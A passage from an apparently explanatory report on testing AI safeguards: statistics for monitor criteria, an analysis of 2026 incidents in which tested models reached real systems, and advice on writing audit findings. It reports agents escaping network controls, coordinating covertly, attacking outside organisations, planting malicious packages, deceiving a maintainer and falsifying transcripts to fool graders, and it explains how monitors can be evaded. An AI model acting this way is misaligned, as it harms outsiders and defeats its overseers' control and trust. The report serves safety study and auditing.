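| True miss rate | Chance of passing with the line at 10 misses | Chance of passing with the line at 4 misses |
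|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 2% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 5% | 58% | 2.6% |
| 6% | 34% | 0.6% |

A monitor that breaches the criterion by missing 6 percent of commands passes a third of the time without the guard band and almost never with it. But with the guard band, a good monitor that misses 2 percent fails more than a third of the time. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss would be, which statistics can't determine.

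A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, to protect the accused. The OIML guide gives the example of police using a radar gun with a typical error of 2 percent where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or more. A driver clocked at 103 km/h gets no ticket, but the reading does not prove that she kept to the limit.

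A monitor that doesn't pass hasn't necessarily failed its criterion. If it misses six of the 200 commands, it doesn't pass under the guarded rule, yet its estimated miss rate is 3 percent, well within the limit. A reviewer who wants 95 percent confidence before announcing that the monitor breaches the criterion would need at least 16 misses. A result of five to 15 misses is inconclusive. In that case, a developer that needs a pass before release should hold the release back, but a journalist or regulator shouldn't report that the monitor failed.

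Decision rules can allow for this. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, gives an example in which the outcome can be pass, fail or retest. It also says that a laboratory may report its measurements without a verdict, leaving customers to decide whether the result meets their needs.

The number of retests needs a limit. If a developer may repeat the 59-test rule until the monitor passes, a monitor that misses 5 percent of commands has about a 39 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. The result of the nuclear version also depends on which batch of runs the engineers use. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it a "remarkable weakness" that a second search may well produce a higher limit than the first.

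AI developers often leave such rules unwritten. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for promising "advanced security red teaming" of its defenses against model theft without explaining what result would be sufficient proof. It says the developer should make the case in advance, and notes that red-teaming gathers evidence but doesn't by itself validate anything.

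### When counting misleads

All these figures assume that each test is a separate draw from the demands the safeguard will face, which is often untrue of AI tests. Suppose a monitor always misses the same 5 percent of scenarios and always catches the rest. Testers who run 60 different scenarios, chosen at random, have about a 95 percent chance of discovering the problem. If they instead run six scenarios ten times each, they still have 60 results, but 54 of those repeat what the first six showed, so the chance of discovering the problem is only 26 percent.

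Repeating a scenario shows how often the monitor misses it, which is useful if the monitor's answers vary, but it doesn't show how many other scenarios the monitor would miss. Testers should therefore report both the number of runs and the number of distinct scenarios, and base any claim about new scenarios on the latter.

Misses can also cluster. IAASA advises auditors to look for a feature that deviations share, such as location or time period, and then to examine every item that has it. A monitor that misses three of 153 commands passes under the rule in the table above. But if all three were in French, and the test contained only three French commands, the monitor may be useless in French. The 2 percent average miss rate, though accurate, would then badly mislead a customer who uses the monitor in French.

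Even a large and varied test may not resemble real use. GAO/CIGIE require auditors to record whether a selection is meant to represent the whole population or was made for some other reason, such as high risk. A sample can be representative only if every item in the population has a chance of selection. Auditors can arrange this for last year's payments because they have a list of them, but nobody has a list of the commands an agent will send next year. Sampling from recent logs is probably the best substitute, though users change what they ask for and a new model may attempt things the old one never did.

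The largest difficulty is an opponent who learns. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether a deviation was an error or intentional, because an intentional one usually has wider implications. A clerk who forgets one signature in 100 will probably keep forgetting at about that rate. But the failure rate will rise if a thief discovers that nobody checks Friday payments, because he will make all his payments then.

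Suppose a monitor catches 999 out of 1,000 harmful commands but always misses one particular kind. Its average miss rate is 0.1 percent, and it would very probably pass every rule in this section. But an attacker who finds the weakness can evade the monitor every time. If the monitor is meant to stop determined attackers, one failure that anyone can reproduce may be enough to reject the design, whatever the average miss rate. A miss that never recurs is much weaker evidence against the design.

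An agent without hostile intent can have a similar effect by trying again whenever something blocks it. If a monitor misses 1 percent of attempts at random, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it. A criterion for such an agent should limit the chance of a miss per task rather than per command.

However, even a reproducible failure doesn't always justify a verdict. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) extends the statistics of benchmarks to adaptive attacks and finds that a result's value depends on how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses, not on how often attacks succeed. If a tester with unlimited time would eventually beat even an acceptable monitor, then beating this one doesn't show that it is unacceptable. The reviewer also needs to know how much effort the attack took and how much attacker effort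 was assumed in the criterion. An attack that took an afternoon is much stronger evidence against the monitor than one that took a team of experts six months, although the second may be just as easy to use once it is published.

### Failures too rare to test for

A tolerable rate of 5 percent suits an auditor who has other evidence to fall back on, but it would be far too high for a safeguard that is the last defense against a disaster. Establishing a lower rate takes about ten times as many tests for each tenfold reduction. With no misses allowed and 95 percent confidence, it takes 299 tests to rule out a miss rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent, and 29,956 for 0.01 percent.

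Kaur finds the same relationship in AI benchmarks. For harms that occur often enough, a benchmark of modest size can provide strong evidence of safety, and a result with no failures then outweighs a single reproduced failure. If a model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 59 independent tests would be about one in 500,000. But below a certain rate of harm, no fixed benchmark of feasible size can provide strong enough evidence. Computers can run thousands of tests overnight, but writing thousands of independent, realistic tests is much harder.

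Aviation engineers ran into this limit long ago. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all airplanes of that type. That could be as many as a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate no worse than about one in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, they can say at best that it has about a 50 percent chance of running that long again. They would therefore have to test it for about a billion hours, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

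Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record supports them, because engineers have also analyzed the system's design and checked its software against its specification. If this work makes them 95 percent confident that there are no critical faults, a period of failure-free testing justifies expecting about ten times as long without a critical failure. Regulators also initially need assurance only for the first few airplanes and the first few months, rather than for the fleet's lifetime, because experience in service then supports the next step. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate on this approach.

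AI developers can borrow part of this method. The code of a simple command block may be short enough for engineers to analyze thoroughly, so a modest number of tests can add a lot of confidence. Engineers can analyze much less of a monitor that is itself a trained model, so any prior confidence in it is harder to justify. A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand as experience accumulates. New airliner types enter service this way, a few planes at a time, but a developer can also release a new model to all its users on the same day.

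## What failed in the 2026 incidents where tested models reached real systems?

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI models had acted against real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice target, often to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one on August 4. The testers had left off the filters that block cyberattacks in public products, as is usual in capability tests.

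Different things failed in these incidents, and not all of the incidents were cases of AI escaping from a test. OpenAI's models got through a boundary it had put around its tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misconfiguration that had left the connection open.

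| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models did | Attacked Hugging Face, ran code on its servers and copied private data | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project | Gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents, and in a fourth that came to light later |
| Safeguards in force | Isolated containers, limits on outbound traffic, security monitoring | A sandbox around the agents, general security monitoring | The models' safety training (the intended network isolation was missing) |
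| Purpose of the safeguards | Prevent uncontrolled network activity and make it visible | Keep agents out of AISI's other systems and flag unusual traffic | Keep the models from harmful acts, even if other safeguards fail |
| What the organization concluded | Misaligned models and gaps in safeguards both contributed, as did a weak response to early warnings | No model escaped the sandbox, but the monitoring was inadequate and the risk judgment out of date | In July, closer to an operational failure. In September, misalignment as well |

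### The boundary at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked.

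This was a safeguard failure as well as misbehavior. OpenAI intended its network controls to prevent risks including uncontrolled outbound activity. Those controls were in force when they were needed to contain the agents, but the agents still got out.

It is less obvious whether the failure was in design or in operation. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, the controls correctly blocked it. The agent then found an indirect route that depended on previously unknown software flaws. The flawed component didn't work as intended, which is an operating failure. But the boundary also had a design failure, because it relied on that component being sound. OpenAI has since concluded that cutting off direct access isn't enough when agents can reach shared services that are connected to the internet.

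OpenAI's monitoring had detected trouble well before the attack. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. An internal team had seen an agent using the first message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July response hadn't grasped its significance.

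The June 27 alert worked, but the decision that followed fell short. The advice to continue was an operating failure if OpenAI's rules already called for a halt in such a case, and a design failure in the response plan if they didn't. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which gives future reviewers a criterion to apply.

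OpenAI's monitoring did less well in July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted until July 13, but OpenAI's next alert came on July 19 and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. The auditors' rule about errors that someone else finds first requires OpenAI to ask whether its monitoring would ever have found the attack.

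METR can't say what failed, because it and OpenAI had agreed to leave the effectiveness of the safeguards out of its investigation. METR studied what the agents did and why. Its report is therefore strong evidence of misbehavior, but citing it as a finding about OpenAI's safeguards goes beyond what METR examined.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents also falsified parts of their transcripts. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. Many could already work out the flag by cheating, so they looked for ways to make it look as if they had obtained it legitimately. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents had obtained the flags.

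METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. In one, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, so the figure doesn't mean that 7 percent of the evidence was false. But its automated search missed at least one case that its researchers knew about, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification.

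OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account. METR found the altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and guessed that a grader would have read the same transcripts.

A falsified transcript can show an agent running a command it never ran, so a reviewer who claims that the agent ran it needs support from a record the agent couldn't change, much as auditors must test information that a company produces about itself. Some outside support existed in this case. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.

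METR also checked whether its transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the message board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts were missing a little of what the agent had done.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of them summarized an episode without making clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by the agents doing the analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. Its counts and quotations are therefore more reliable than its general account of the attacking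 agents' motives.

### Open internet access at AISI

AISI compared two practice networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

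AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, which separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But no agent tried to escape, so the lack of escapes is not evidence that the sandbox is strong.

There was also no barrier between the agents and the internet that could have failed, because AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. If AISI aimed to test models without exposing outsiders to harm, this was a design failure.

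General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Because this monitoring did eventually produce an alert, the main fault was again in the design. AISI had no safeguard designed to watch the evaluation while it was running, which could have acted sooner.

The maintainer's refusal shouldn't count as evidence that AISI's safeguards worked, because maintainers of public software aren't part of those safeguards, just as an auditor isn't part of a company's internal control. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

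### Why 19 actions are not a rate

Counting the runs in which each model overstepped is a better measure of how often this happens than counting actions. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 percent). Dividing the 19 actions by all 122 runs gives about 16 percent, but this isn't the share of runs in which models overstepped, because an agent can take many actions in one run. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

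Even these percentages apply only to this test. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That probably made it more likely to overstep, though AISI saw the same behavior in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

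The clean results for the other five models are also weak evidence, because those models shared the remaining 44 runs, about nine each on average. A model that oversteps in 20 percent of runs would still have about a 13 percent chance of not overstepping in nine independent runs.

### Anthropic's first verdict

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, each with a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name very similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for it, and broke into another organization's systems.

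In each case the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments. The isolation Anthropic was relying on was therefore not in place, as with the coding agent's block that an engineer found switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* contrasts this with AISI's test, where the internet access was deliberate.

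On July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also credited the research model with stopping once it recognized a real target. But it noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing real systems, and that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behavior in the lengths it went to.

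On September 9, Anthropic revised that conclusion. It still blamed the misconfiguration, but it also found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

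### What a model says it believed

Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system, Anthropic showed each output it had received during the incident, in isolation, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified a system as real in about 1 percent of its actions.

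The gap shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but the size of the gap may exaggerate the bias. The fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance gave some reason to expect a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent normally).

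Opus 4.7's answers also depended on the question. 75 percent of the time, it answered that it was authorized to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no permission.

An auditor would treat all these answers as inquiry, the weakest kind of test. Still, Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable when the methods agree, but in July Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning alone and was misled.

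### Changing the evidence and running the model again

A better way to find out why a model acted is to change what it sees and check whether its behavior changes. Anthropic's researchers did this by resampling. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it, ran the model from there many times, and had another AI model judge whether the first model still took the action. If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought everything was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop.

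Anthropic cut off the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the system was real, such as production certificates, and reran the model from there. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the added signs.

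The model stopped uploading the package by its original route entirely only when Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of reruns. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because Mythos 5 mostly held back when told outright that a target was real. But the explanation did not account for the model going ahead when the target merely might be real, which is why Anthropic calls its conduct reckless.

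The same method gave different answers for the other two models.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Outcome measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Details of the real company made to look fake | Stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Statement that the target is real, inserted in its reasoning | Stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target is an established business | Engages with the real target | 69% | 67% |
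| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system forbidding access | Engages with the real target | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator forbidding access | Engages with the real target | 69% | 0% |

The research model's good conduct was mostly luck. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that the three incidents were consistent with more advanced models behaving better, because its newest model had stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from the same point, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, though these covered only ten actions and it might have stopped later. Even so, a single outcome, good or bad, is poor evidence of how often a model will behave that way.

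Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further proof did not change its behavior. It held back when information showed that it lacked permission. Training models only to recognize real systems would therefore have done little to change what Opus 4.7 did.

These experiments are limited as tests of cause. Each rerun starts from a transcript in which the model is already well into its plan, and the models tended to continue whatever they were doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model that had seen the same evidence from the start might have behaved differently. AI graders also scored the reruns, and people couldn't check all the scores. Anthropic has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage,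 which is sensible because a grader that is too strict is likely to be too strict in both conditions being compared.

Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal activity. These tools gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

### Would the models do it again?

A handful of transcripts can't show how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs, respectively.

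These rates, like the scores from Anthropic's other automated audits, can't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior.

Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the replication, it had said that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. It was right, so these runs can't show whether the model would be equally willing to act when it is wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in the original incident.

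Comparing the models is more informative than the rates, but their ranking depends on the scenario. In another simulated test, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent.

Anthropic also found a likely contributor in how it trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that it couldn't complete an impossible task. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within normal variation. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. If training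 counts as a safeguard, this looks like a design failure, though Anthropic says it hasn't found a single root cause.

### The incident that the search missed

Anthropic's July search missed an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. In July, it had dated the earliest incidents to April.

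The model had first tried to quit using a command meant for abandoning the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working, and the model tried to quit seven more times. This is the clearest operating failure in any of the incidents, because the safeguard existed but failed when the model used it. Resampling suggests that such an exit matters. When Anthropic gave the research model a clear way to abandon its task without penalty, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

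The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, and it missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had access. Anthropic could soundly report that it had found three incidents in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but not that there were only three in total, because that conclusion assumed no other runs had internet access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

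Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four cases aren't many. A search that detects only 80 percent of incidents would find all four about 41 percent of the time, if each detection were independent. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. A more demanding check would be to plant invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts, without telling the people who designed the search, and count how many the search finds.

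### "Would have been blocked"

In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but did not describe any test. By September, it had run several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
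| Auto mode, which approves or denies each action | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |

The July claim held for the cyber classifiers. For auto mode it held in two incidents out of three, by Anthropic's estimate.

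The classifiers' success is good evidence that they recognize hacking, but little evidence that they can distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so there would have been no test with the classifiers on. When Anthropic ran them on only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of turns, including many from before the model reached the internet.

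The offline monitor failed to flag Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic had made the same mistake in July, when it relied on the model's own statements about what it believed.

A replay also can't fully show what an agent would do after a block, because the original agent was never blocked. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode with similar actions, and auto mode blocked those too. Anthropic thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped the model, but says it hasn't tested this enough to know how often the model would get around it.

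OpenAI similarly says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested its monitors on records of the incident, which is much better than merely asserting the result. But it also says that it used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. If the tested system included those improvements, the result is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different. An alert also would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the run continue.

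### Operational failure or misalignment?

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is probably right, but it doesn't rule out a failure in the models as well. Isolation was supposed to keep the models off the internet, and training was supposed to keep them from harming outsiders if something else went wrong, so a single act can show that both fell short. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to" one kind of failure than the other, which treated the two as alternatives and made evidence of a misconfiguration look like evidence against misalignment. OpenAI avoided this in August by reporting both misaligned models and gaps in its safeguards.

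Anthropic had good reasons to publish quickly. It began its search on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and disclosed them a week later. The two affected organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions and needed to know what had happened to their systems. An explanation of the models' motives could have waited. Anthropic described the July post as its current understanding, but it applied that caveat to the whole post. Readers therefore couldn't tell that the number of runs searched was well established while the account of what the models believed was a first guess.

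In August, METR (2026) wrote that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations for similar incidents, that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that a more detailed update would follow. AISI likewise said it couldn't yet be certain when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world.

The September verdict may also change, since it is Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. By mid-October, METR researchers also had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi,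 2026). The January incident has the most left to investigate, because Anthropic assessed it only preliminarily and ran none of its resampling experiments on that transcript.

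## How should a finding be written so that the observation and the verdict stay apart?

A finding should record what happened and what the reviewer concludes in separate, dated fields. Reviewers can then revise the conclusion without rewriting the facts. Anthropic's July post applied one caveat to both, so readers couldn't tell which part was likely to change.

### Criteria, condition, cause and effect

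US government auditors already write findings in parts. *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, divides a finding into four elements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published the current edition in 2024. That edition covers performance audits (which examine how well a program works) that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

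| Element | Meaning | Observed or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The situation that exists | Observed |
| Criteria | What a law, policy or standard requires or expects | Chosen, ideally in advance |
| Cause | Whatever is responsible for the gap between condition and criteria | Judged |
| Effect | The actual or potential consequences of the gap | Observed if the harm has happened, otherwise judged |

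Only the condition is purely observation, and even there an auditor can include a verdict by mistake. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for auditors, defines the condition to include "the extent to which the criteria are met". An auditor who follows that definition may write "the monitor fell short of 95 percent" when the condition should be "the monitor flagged 52 of 60 actions".

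The cause often determines what kind of failure occurred. GAO's list of common causes includes poorly designed policies or procedures, which corresponds to design failure, and inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect implementation, which corresponds to operating failure. It also includes factors that management can't control, so a gap between condition and criteria doesn't always mean that a control was deficient.

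In one of GAO's examples, the finding is that an organization broke a law, and the cause is a badly designed control. This structure works less well for AI agents, because a monitor that misses a forbidden act didn't cause the agent to attempt it. Writing two findings is clearer, one on whether the agent followed its instructions and one on whether the monitor met its required detection rate.

### A record for AI safeguards

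Besides the four elements, the record of a finding about an AI safeguard should state the test conditions, which claim in the safety case the finding bears on, and whether there was a demand on the safeguard. It should also give the reviewer's confidence in the proposed cause, say who gave the verdict and when, and include any dissent.

GAO requires government auditors to report the views of the officials they audit. Auditors who disagree with those views must explain why, and they must change the report if the officials' objections are valid and well supported. An AI developer could require the same of anyone reviewing a safeguard, since the engineers who run it often know things about it that the reviewer doesn't.

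Suppose the company with the coding agent also has a monitor that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff to prohibited ones. The safety case claims that the monitoring system flags at least 95 percent of prohibited actions, whichever tool the agent uses. The system consists of the monitor and the connections that bring it the agent's actions. In April it missed two of 153 test actions, few enough to support the claim under the company's rule.

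On June 3, an engineer reading the database's log notices that the agent has copied a table of customer records to a shared folder, which its instructions forbid. She opens one record for the agent and another for the monitoring system. The second one says:

> At 09:10 the agent copied a customer table to a shared folder. The monitor's log contains no flag. The cause is unknown. There is no verdict yet, because one miss doesn't breach a 95 percent criterion. A test is due on June 4.

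The next day, testers send 60 prohibited actions through a copy of the system, each from a different scenario. The monitor flags 52 and misses eight. Under the company's rule, seven or more misses in 60 is a breach, because a monitor that misses 5 percent of prohibited actions would miss that many only about 3 percent of the time. The head of safety records a provisional fail and removes the agent's access to the database that evening. A week later, the engineers have found the main cause.

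| Field | Provisional record, June 4 | Revised record, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The monitor flagged 52 of 60 prohibited actions | Same count. All six actions sent through the database tool were among the eight misses |
| Conditions | Monitor version 3, all tools on, 60 different scenarios | Same, plus a software update to the database tool on May 12 |
| Claim | The monitoring system flags at least 95% of prohibited actions, whichever tool the agent uses | Same |
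| Criterion | At least 95% flagged; seven or more misses in 60 is a breach | Same |
| Demand | 60 on the monitoring system | 60 on the monitoring system, but only 54 on the monitor, because six actions never reached it |
| Proposed cause | Monitor overloaded (low confidence) | The update broke the database tool's connection to the monitor (high confidence). Two misses remain unexplained |
| Severity | Not yet known | Material weakness: for 23 days the agent could copy customer records without any alert |
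| Verdict | Provisional fail (head of safety, June 4) | Operating failure of the monitoring system; no verdict on the monitor alone (head of safety, June 11) |
| Dissent | None | The database engineer calls it a design failure, because nothing checked that actions were reaching the monitor |

The criterion stayed the same throughout, and the original count is still in the record. The main change was to the stated cause, and with it the company's view of which part had failed.

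The demand field prevents the company from claiming that its monitor met the criterion on the grounds that it flagged 52 of the 54 actions that reached it, or 96 percent. The claim covers the monitoring system, so the six lost actions also count. Even for the monitor alone, 52 of 54 doesn't justify a pass, because a monitor that missed 5 percent of actions would do at least that well about half the time.

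The engineers had good reason to be confident in the cause, because the monitor flagged all six database actions when they restored the old connection and sent the actions again. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, similarly treat a root cause as a hypothesis to test. In their example, engineers suspect memory leaks, corrupted data or overheating when a system keeps crashing. They settle on memory leaks after testing, and the crashes stop once they update the memory software. Lee and colleagues warn that this reasoning is prone to confirmation bias, which is a reason to record the rejected causes too.

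The dissenting engineer is also right that a design that lets a connection fail unnoticed for 23 days is deficient. Recording her view matters because a company that saw only an operating failure might repair the connection and leave the design unchanged.

Even the observation involves some judgment, because someone had to decide that all 60 actions were prohibited. If a reviewer later decides that two of the missed actions were allowed, six misses out of 58 remain. A system that missed 5 percent of prohibited actions would miss at least six of 58 about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence would no longer be strong enough for a fail. The record should include who labeled the actions, the policy they used, and the actions themselves, so that others can check the labels.

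### "The model escaped our controls"

Summarizing the events of June 3 as "the model escaped our controls" would leave out what the model did and which control was involved. "Escaped" suggests a deliberate breakout, but the agent had copied a table with a tool it was allowed to use. The summary would also give a verdict on every control, including the block on deletions, which had nothing to do with the incident.

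A better summary on the evening of June 4 would be:

> On June 3 the agent copied customer records to a shared folder, against its instructions, and our monitoring system did not flag it. In a test the next day, the system flagged 52 of 60 prohibited actions. We require 95 percent, so we have provisionally recorded a failure. We don't yet know the cause. The agent has no access to the database while we investigate.

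This is longer, but a reader can check each sentence separately, and the company will have to revise only the last three as it learns more.

Writing that the monitor "failed to flag" eight actions sounds like a verdict, whereas "did not flag" leaves the verdict to the criterion. GAO advises auditors to avoid adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism or unsupported conclusions. The same advice applies to words that excuse, such as "a minor monitoring anomaly". GAO also tells auditors to relate the number of problems to the number of cases examined, which matters here because eight misses would be alarming in a test of ten actions but excellent in a test of 1,000.

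If auditors discover after publication that their evidence didn't support a finding, GAO requires them to tell everyone who received the report and to replace any copy on their website with a public notice. They then decide whether to do more audit work and reissue the report. A developer that edits an incident post without announcing the change leaves earlier readers relying on the old version.

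### Which claims to suspend

After a fail, the company has to find every claim that relied on the safeguard. Some of them may not mention monitoring at all.

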